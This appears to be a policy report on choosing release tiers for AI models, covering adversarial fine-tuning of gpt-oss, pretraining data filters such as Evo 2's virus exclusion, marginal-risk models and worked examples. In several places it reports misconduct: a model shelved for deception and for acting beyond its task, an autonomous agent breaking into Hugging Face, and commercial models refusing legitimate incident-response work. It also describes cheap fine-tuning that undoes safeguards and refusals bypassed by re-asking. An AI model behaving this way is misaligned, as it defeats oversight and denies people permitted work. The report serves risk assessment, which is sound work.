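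The team wanted to know whether the altered models reached the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so the team compared the altered models with it. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

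In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory know-how but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It struggled most with finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one such test, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests at least one other open model came close.

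The cybersecurity training achieved little. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and the model remained behind o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with cybersecurity.

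OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the weights. Three outside reviewers (the evaluator METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) had examined the method beforehand and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. One change was a new troubleshooting test based on procedures that do not appear online, so that models could not have seen the answers.

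The comparison with other open models was uneven because the team fine-tuned only its own model. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which supports the conclusion that the release added little. The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High is less certain, since a real attacker might train it better than OpenAI did. The team had fairly small sets of specialist data, gave the model simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

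Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because several releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. The baseline changed during their study, when Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and OpenAI added them to the comparison.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, especially to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut seems to have had little effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability, was trained on the uncut datasets, yet with its refusals removed it did no better on biology than expected for a model of that ability.

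O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing hazardous text much more thoroughly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The strictest filter searched for terms associated with biological threats and removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

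To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

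The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, in 10,000 steps. Filtering held up far better than safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

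In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of a 10,000-step fine-tuning run at about $50. They estimate that an attacker who already has a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands, and they expect good data to be harder to obtain. The creators of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

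A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The practical harm may be limited, because a person who can find the abstract can read it without the model.

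This weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a store of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, in which a developer confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and cuts that part out before release. The developer can then give trusted users the complete version and everyone else the reduced one.

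The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, weaker than other open models of their size and not trained to follow instructions, so the results may not hold for a leading chatbot. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour, since models trained without toxic text can still produce it, possibly because writing abuse doesn't require precise facts.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

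Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and write new sequences. Its developers trained it on nine trillion base pairs, the paired letters of the genetic code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* calls it the largest fully open biological AI model.

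Because they intended to publish Evo 2, the developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. BioNews reports that when someone asked the model for the sequence of a human virus, it produced only random DNA. But anyone can fine-tune the published weights on human virus genomes, which are available in public databases.

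Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of letters the model's prediction is split between at each position. Random guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of four. On the 110 genomes, the median fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On 12 other viral genomes that the model had not been trained on, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73 on those 12, and its difference from 3.55 was not statistically significant.

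The team also tested whether the models could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape the immune system. Neither the original Evo 2 nor the fine-tuned version had been trained on this virus. On this test, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The original did no better than guessing, the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a tool designed for the task, scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored some ability, but much less than an existing specialised tool offered.

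In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined how far the restored knowledge extended by fine-tuning the same version of Evo 2 on related viruses and testing it on one they had held back. When the viruses belonged to the same genus, a group of closely related species, the model needed less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 chip to predict the unseen species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind in its original training data. Progress was much slower across genera. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A developer that removes only the most dangerous species from the training data can therefore expect little protection, because their close relatives remain.

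Wei and colleagues then tested how well the model predicts the effects of mutations on human viruses. They scored how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 meaning the same order. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning on an H100, the score rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter. Evo 2's internal calculations contained some of the relevant information even before fine-tuning, and testing only the model's answers could miss it.

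Neither team had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training their own protein models, based on ESM-2, with and without viral proteins. The models ranged from eight million to three billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering lowered the score for predicting mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score for other proteins almost unchanged. Restoring the lost performance cost at most $79 in computing time and took less than half a per cent as much data as the original training.

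Both the damage from filtering and the cost of repairing it grew with the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But they trained only one model of each kind, so the trend is uncertain. A single family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, so an average score can make a filter look broader than it is.

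The filter may also be less effective in larger models on some tasks. *ViroBench* (2026) compares how well DNA models classify viruses and identify their hosts. The largest Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, sometimes matched or beat models trained specifically on viruses. Its training on viruses that infect bacteria may have helped. Black, Wei and their colleagues tested only the version with seven billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest one.

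GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that data filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. This seems right for Evo 2, because the missing data are public and computing is cheap. A developer could still filter an open model's training data as one obstacle among several, but it should judge the release by what the model can do after someone has trained it on the excluded data.

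### Grading biological data by hazard

If an attacker can undo a filter only with the data it removed, restricting access to that data could make the filter last longer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data about viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access at each level.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
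| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users with hardware security keys |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use; work in a secure environment |
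| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced versions of these traits, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening; work in a secure environment with further checks |

The grades would affect who can receive a model as well as who can receive the data. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to use the most sensitive data in trusted research environments, like those that hold patient records. No one could take the weights of a model trained on high-hazard material out of these environments, whatever release tier its developer preferred.

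If the proposal keeps attackers from getting the data they need for fine-tuning, developers would have less reason to worry about publishing filtered models. Maiwald and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Their models needed data from a virus family to predict it well, and learned little about it from other families.

The largest gap is that the rules would cover only new data. The genomes missing from Evo 2 match the description of BDL-1, but those already in public databases would stay there, and anyone could repeat the fine-tuning experiments. The restrictions would be more effective for detailed laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet and that are expensive to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences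 alone, and that they would have to revise the grades if this approach proved powerful enough.

The proposal also needs institutions that do not exist. Bloomfield and colleagues ask the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. They also ask Congress to pay for secure computing that small laboratories could use. Researchers would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal. Restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. Other countries with large biology sectors would have to adopt similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all.

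### Untested skills, later tools and combinations

Developers cannot test the harm they most fear, so they use safer stand-ins such as exam questions, simulated networks and predictions about known viruses. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet converts scores like theirs into a level of biological risk. Black and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 could predict viral sequences but not whether it could design them. An average score may also measure the wrong thing, because an attacker can tolerate many failures. Black and colleagues suggest a model that usually produces nonsense but occasionally designs a workable new virus could be more dangerous than one that reliably predicts familiar viruses.

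As with privacy attacks, a failed attempt may only mean that the test was too weak. Black and colleagues therefore call for "rule-out" tests, which are sensitive enough to show that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Researchers do not yet know how to run such tests. Until they do, a developer should report how hard its testers tried, including their budget, tools and data, so that others can judge how much weight to give a failed attempt.

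Test results also go out of date as other software improves. The gpt-oss models failed at cybersecurity mainly because they were poor agents, and a later user can run the same weights inside better software. AI agents can also help with the engineering needed to remove safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* and similar studies measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, but *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, argues that the expertise needed to carry out those steps is a fragile barrier. Once an agent can supply that expertise, the attacker mainly has to pay for computing. GovAI likewise expects language models to help people remove safeguards from open biological models.

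A model that barely passes when tested with current agents may fail with those available a year later. A developer can retest and restrict a hosted model but cannot recall open weights, so open weights need a wider margin of safety.

People also combine models, and tests of each one alone may miss what they can do together. Black and colleagues call this the "daisy-chain" problem, because the output of one tool can become the input of another. A specialised tool may make up for the weakness of a general one, or a user may split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and give them to different models. Developers can test a model with the tools people already use alongside it, as OpenAI did when it gave gpt-oss a web browser, but they have to guess which tools will come later.

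## Choosing the tier

Once a developer has checked its training data and tested the model, it has two limits on release. The data limit is the widest tier that the law and the developer's agreements allow. The risk limit is the widest tier at which the worst plausible misuse is still acceptable. The narrower of the two applies. For example, if a supplier's agreement restricts a model to approved researchers, the developer cannot publish it, however harmless it is. A model that would help someone make a weapon should stay restricted even if all its training data are in the public domain.

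A developer can find the risk limit by starting with open weights and moving to more restricted tiers until one passes. A model that is too risky to offer as a download may be safe enough to host, because the host keeps control of it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model stays acceptably safe even with its safeguards removed, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model needs a restricted tier or a staged release. A red model has crossed a preset line in a field such as biology or cybersecurity, and the developer suspends its release.

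The data limit and the risk limit sometimes restrict different things. For example, a privacy check might allow anyone to use a hosted model but rule out sharing copies, while the risk test might allow a few laboratories to have copies but rule out public use. The developer has to respect both limits, so it can offer only hosted access, and only to those laboratories.

The developer need not choose the widest release that the limits allow. It still has to compare the harms and benefits of each permitted tier, and it will overstate the harms if it counts damage that people could do without the model.

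### Marginal risk

The harm that a release adds to what people could already do by other means is its marginal risk. A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads adds little if an online encyclopedia has the same explanation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
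2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Estimate what the release would add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two threats themselves, and found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and anyone with a laptop could then use the result. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models.

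The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a test from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A developer should therefore date its assessment and repeat it for the next model.

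The result also depends on the baseline. Open release may add a lot of risk relative to a world without the model, but it adds less relative to hosted access to the same model if users can easily get past the host's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues advise developers to examine those safeguards rather than assume that a closed release is safe.

A substitute counts only if it is good enough for the harmful task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared leading open-weight models with older closed ones. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly weaker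 than the best closed American models. An attacker might find GLM-5.2 adequate against a poorly maintained website but useless against a well-defended bank.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision. It has no method for weighing marginal risk against the benefits of openness, leaves out the downsides of withholding a model, and covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

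### Whom a restriction delays

Commey built a mathematical model that puts harms and benefits on one scale. It compares four policies for a model that can help both attackers and defenders:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or gates it.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes at once, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
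- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once with almost no safeguards.

Three groups use the model. If the developer restricts access, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also look for alternatives, but they often have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and act mainly when a tool is easy to obtain.

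When access to a model is restricted, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long the group has been searching. If the rate is λ (lambda) per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

The next step is to add up the time each group can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate ρ, the total is λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ)). At Commey's rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. The total rises with λ, so restriction favours sophisticated adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

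Immediate release gives the capability to everyone who would otherwise still lack a substitute. The chance that a group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate at which it finds substitutes. After one year, the chance is 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, so release adds more to the defenders if the model is equally useful to both. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the one-year chances are 82% and 22%, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

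These results do not show that a developer should publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other route to the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. Adversaries may also do more damage with a given capability than defenders can prevent. Commey therefore accounts for casual misuse, the wider benefits of access and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights before ranking the policies.

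If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not limit what that state can do. The developer then has to justify the restriction by the other harms it prevents, and weigh these against what defenders lose without access to the model.

### Whether defenders get a head start

A defender-first window works only if defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

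μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the yearly rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before it closes.

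| | Slow defenders, fast adversaries | Fast defenders, slower adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate μ | 0.5 (average two years) | 2.5 (average about five months) |
| Substitution rate λ | 4 (average three months) | 0.95 (average about 13 months) |
| Window τ | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| μ/(μ + λ) | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Probability of a head start | 0.11 | 0.60 |

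A longer window would not help the slow defenders, whose chance cannot exceed one in nine. A full year would raise the fast defenders' chance to 0.70, but more time after that would add almost nothing. A developer that wants to improve the odds should therefore start with deployment, for example by paying for engineers to test and install fixes. The formula leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, so the real chances may be lower.

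Nobody has measured λ, but the lag between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of it for adversaries who wait to download an open model. If those adversaries waited six months on average, λ would be 2, and the fast defenders' chance in a half-year window would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January 2026. But adversaries may steal a model sooner, or need months to learn to use one they have downloaded.

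A second mathematical model more strongly supports giving defenders early access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats release as a game in which a laboratory decides when each side gets its newest AI model. Attackers have to find a flaw and write an attack. Defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and distribute a fix, and then wait for users to install it. If both sides get the model at once, attackers still have an advantage because they have fewer steps to complete. If neither gets it, both keep using the previous generation. Giving it to defenders first works better than either policy across the range of capability estimates used, which came from a panel of language models.

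This result assumes that attackers remain a generation behind until the public release. Commey drops this assumption, so the benefit of the early-access window depends on how soon attackers get something comparable. Early access is therefore most useful for a model that is well ahead of its substitutes, and the developer should start the window before those substitutes catch up.

### How often each policy wins

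With Commey's starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Safeguarded open weights are a close second, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. The 1.72-year figure is not a recommendation, because the model capped the window at two years and the result is close to that cap.

Commey then varied 13 inputs together and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. A second run used wider ranges for every input.

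| Policy | Share of wins, reference ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In a third run with narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time, less than a quarter of its share with the wide ranges. The difference comes from the choice of ranges. The shares describe the combinations Commey chose to try, so open release's 43.6% share is not the probability that open release is right.

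Controlled access won 2.5% of the combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider release went from low to high. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% to 12.9% across its range. A developer with limited time should therefore study casual misuse and the benefits of access at least as carefully as the abilities of foreign intelligence services.

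All these inputs are assumptions. Commey lists the missing measurements, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work. The starting values also give open weights larger general benefits than controlled access, and the tests vary the size of this advantage but never reverse it. The number of wins for open release is therefore weak evidence for a reader who doubts the advantage. The model is more useful for identifying what a release review should ask than for answering those questions.

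### The case for openness

Outsiders who have a model's weights can check its developer's claims without asking permission, but with a hosted model they can study only what the developer allows. Kapoor and colleagues point out that built-in safeguards can also prevent legitimate research, such as simulations of online behaviour that have to include abusive speech.

Open weights also spread power among more companies. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, and other companies could build on the result without paying that. When a few companies host all the strong models, they alone decide what the models may output, and a fault in one model affects every product that relies on it. A developer that sells access also profits from restricting it, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, and Commey warns that such a developer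 may restrict access more than is good for society.

Poorer users gain from the lower prices of open-weight models and from the freedom to adapt them, for instance to a language that large companies neglect. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. A small charity testing its own defences would pay the same prices.

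Restrictions can also hinder defenders in an emergency. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the response team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with commercial AI models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. A host could avoid such refusals by approving emergency responders in advance, but responders it had not approved would still be refused.

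### The case for restriction

A developer cannot recall published weights, so a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken restriction. This favours caution when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for new models, because nobody has yet tried to misuse them outside a test. *Beyond the Binary* adds that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe, since their abilities are still growing.

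Restricting a model's release also keeps dangerous tools from people who could not make them. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and share the altered copy, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. The difficulty of removing safeguards therefore protects the public only until one team succeeds. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

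The people harmed often receive none of the benefit. A woman whose classmates make fake sexual images of her did not accept that risk in return for cheaper software. She also has no effective remedy against the model, because the copies are on other people's laptops.

Even a short delay can be valuable. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. If attackers had got the model at the same time as Mozilla, they could have looked for those flaws too.

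Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up over several releases. A developer that justifies a release by pointing to substitutes already available can miss this, because each release becomes a substitute that the next developer can point to. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 partly because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Anthropic's caution had limited effect, but general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the DeepSeek model may not have been a true substitute.

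For most models, the case for openness is stronger than the case for restriction, because most add little to what people can already do and many users benefit from having a copy. The reverse is true when a model would give many people a severely harmful ability they have no other way to get. For models between these extremes, a developer should compare open weights with the best restricted tier, because some of the benefits of openness do not require publication. A university can study weights from a gated download, and a hospital can run a copy under contract. Poor users and small groups of defenders gain least from restricted tiers, since they are least likely to pass vetting or to know that they can apply.

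### Matrices and size limits

Developers need a way to turn these arguments into a decision that others can check. Few developers had written rules for access when *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposed an Access Assessment Matrix. The matrix pairs styles of access, such as chat, fine-tuning and downloadable weights, with groups of users, such as the public, researchers and governments. The developer tests what the model can do under each style of access and estimates the skill, time and resources of each group. It also commits in advance to the conditions under which it will widen or withdraw access.

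A matrix lets the developer make different access decisions for different groups. It also exposes gaps, such as a plan to admit "trusted researchers" without defining them. But it provides no method for weighing the risks and benefits in each cell, and the cells are not independent, since model weights given to researchers may reach the public.

A simpler method is to set the tier by the number of parameters. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of language models from SAGEA, a developer that specialises in South Asian languages. SAGEA publishes the weights of the five-billion-parameter model and offers the ten-billion-parameter model under commercial and research licences or through an API. For the 27-billion-parameter model, users need a licence or a place on a waiting list. Applicants may have to explain their intended use and how they would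 prevent abuse.

Size is a poor measure of danger across model families, although larger models from the same family are usually more capable. Jha and colleagues report that their 27-billion-parameter model beats specialised 32-billion-parameter models on tests of logic and mathematics. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models of the previous year, so a fixed size limit lets through more capable models every year. A small model trained on biological data may also be more dangerous in biology than a much larger one that drafts business letters. Because size is easy to measure and known before training starts, developers can reasonably use it to decide how much testing a model needs, but they should set the tier by the test results.

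A developer should write down its reasons and what would change them, whichever tool it uses. Commey suggests reopening the decision when a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, someone removes the safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised.

### Three invented models

A European university trains a neural network on the records of 40,000 patients to predict which of them will return to hospital within a month. Its agreement with the hospital lets it share models only with researchers who accept the same terms, so the contract permits a gated download. Privacy law is stricter and permits only hosted access for vetted partners, because the network resists the privacy attacks in the release check but has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The risk test raises almost no concern, since a criminal would gain little from predicting readmissions,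 so privacy law determines the tier.

Hosted access would be awkward here because other hospitals would have to send their patients' records to the university, which creates a new privacy problem. The university therefore tries a simple formula with 30 adjustable numbers. It has more than 1,300 patients for each number, well above the statistical minimum of ten, and the formula passes its privacy checks. The formula may be slightly less accurate than the network, but the law would now allow open weights, so the contract becomes the stricter limit.

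The university releases the formula under a research-use licence with a gated download, so other hospitals can test it on their own computers. They cannot use it in routine care until the hospital that supplied the records agrees to wider terms. The university should ask for that agreement, because the university has found no harm to patients that this restriction would prevent.

A company's new voice-cloning model can imitate anyone's voice from ten seconds of speech in 40 languages. The company trained it on recordings by paid actors whose contracts allow publication, so the training data permits any release tier up to open weights.

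The main threat is fraud, such as a phone call from a criminal imitating the victim's son and asking for money. The criminal doesn't need to fine-tune the model, because it is built to imitate voices. If the best downloadable tools need several minutes of clear speech and work well only in English, the marginal risk is small for English speakers who already have that much speech online and much larger for everyone else. The company could add a hidden signal that marks the speech as artificial, but anyone with the weights could remove it.

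The company considers giving banks and phone companies a year to prepare before it publishes. It estimates that they need two years on average to change their procedures (μ = 0.5 per year), and that criminals will find a comparable tool in one year on average (λ = 1 per year). The chance that the banks and phone companies are ready before the company publishes and before criminals find a comparable tool is 0.5/1.5 × (1 − e^(−1.5)), or 0.26. This is too low to justify publishing on a fixed date.

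Most of the benefits do not require the weights. Audiobook publishers and people who are losing their speech to illness can use a hosted service that requires the speaker to read out a random sentence to show consent. The company chooses general hosted access. It also gives copies to a few vetted teams that build detectors for artificial speech, because they need to generate large numbers of examples and test how easily someone could alter them. If a comparable tool becomes freely available in all 40 languages, the marginal risk of publishing will fall, and the company should reconsider its choice.

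A laboratory trains a model with three billion parameters to design new proteins for medicines. All its training data are public and free to use, and the laboratory left out the proteins of viruses that infect humans. These data allow release at any tier up to open weights.

In the worst-case test, the laboratory fine-tunes the model on public virus data and restores the knowledge that filtering had removed, for less than $100. It therefore has to judge an open release as if it had never filtered the training data. Next it compares the model with substitutes. Suppose one in five of the model's designs for harmless proteins works in experiments, against one in 25 for the best downloadable tool. The laboratory cannot safely test harmful designs, so it does not know whether the model has the same advantage there. Few people have the skills to turn a design into a weapon, but anyone who did so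 could cause enormous harm, and the laboratory could not recall the weights once released. It decides to keep every copy in a secure environment.

Some groups can still have more access than others, so the laboratory draws up a matrix.

| | Predicting a protein's structure | Designing proteins | Fine-tuning | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hosted | No | No | No |
| Approved research laboratories | Hosted | Hosted, with checks on each design | Hosted, after a review of the data | No |
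| Biosecurity testers under NDA | Hosted | Hosted, without the checks | Hosted | Inside a secure environment |

Under SAGEA's size rule, the laboratory would have published this model, because it is smaller than the one SAGEA gives away. Restricting it will still hamper research, because a university that cannot get approval will have to work with the tool that succeeds one time in 25. The laboratory should therefore offer free hosted access to approved researchers who cannot pay, and set a deadline for deciding on applications. It should also compare its model with new downloadable ones every few months. If one of them reaches a similar success rate, withholding the weights will protect few people and mainly hold up researchers who want to study or adapt the model.

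## Keeping a model in-house

When a developer keeps a model in-house, no outsiders can use it. This is stricter than the approach of the protein laboratory, which kept every copy of its model but let approved outsiders use it. A developer may need this tier if even hosted access would break a data agreement, if the model has failed a safety test, or if the safeguards for outside users are unfinished. The developer may also want to hide its progress from competitors.

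### Telling the reasons apart

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That ability makes the problem more serious, because nobody may be watching when the model exceeds its instructions.

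Anthropic has also paused model launches. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as one of the company's voluntary safety steps in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A developer may pause a launch because its misuse filters are unfinished. These filters mainly guard against harmful requests from customers, so the developer can reasonably let its own staff use the model in the meantime.

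An outsider usually has only the developer's word for its reasons, but each reason should lead to different behaviour.

| Stated reason | What an outsider would expect to see | What should end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The data may not leave | The developer names the law or agreement | New terms, or retraining without the data |
| The model failed a safety test | The developer names the test and limits its own staff's use too | A retrained model that passes |
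| Safeguards are unfinished | Staff use continues, and the developer says what the safeguards must achieve | Safeguards that meet that standard |
| Commercial secrecy | Staff use the model freely, and the developer gives no test or condition for release | A change in the developer's interests |

Staff access is the most useful sign of whether a developer is acting on its stated reason for keeping a model in-house. A deceptive model is dangerous inside the company too, so a developer that cites deception and then gives the model to every employee is not acting on that reason. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company and when it ships a model to users.

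The reasons can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything about its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Keeping a training method secret protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow a dangerous race. An outsider cannot tell from the secrecy alone which of these the company cares about more.

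### Protecting the weights

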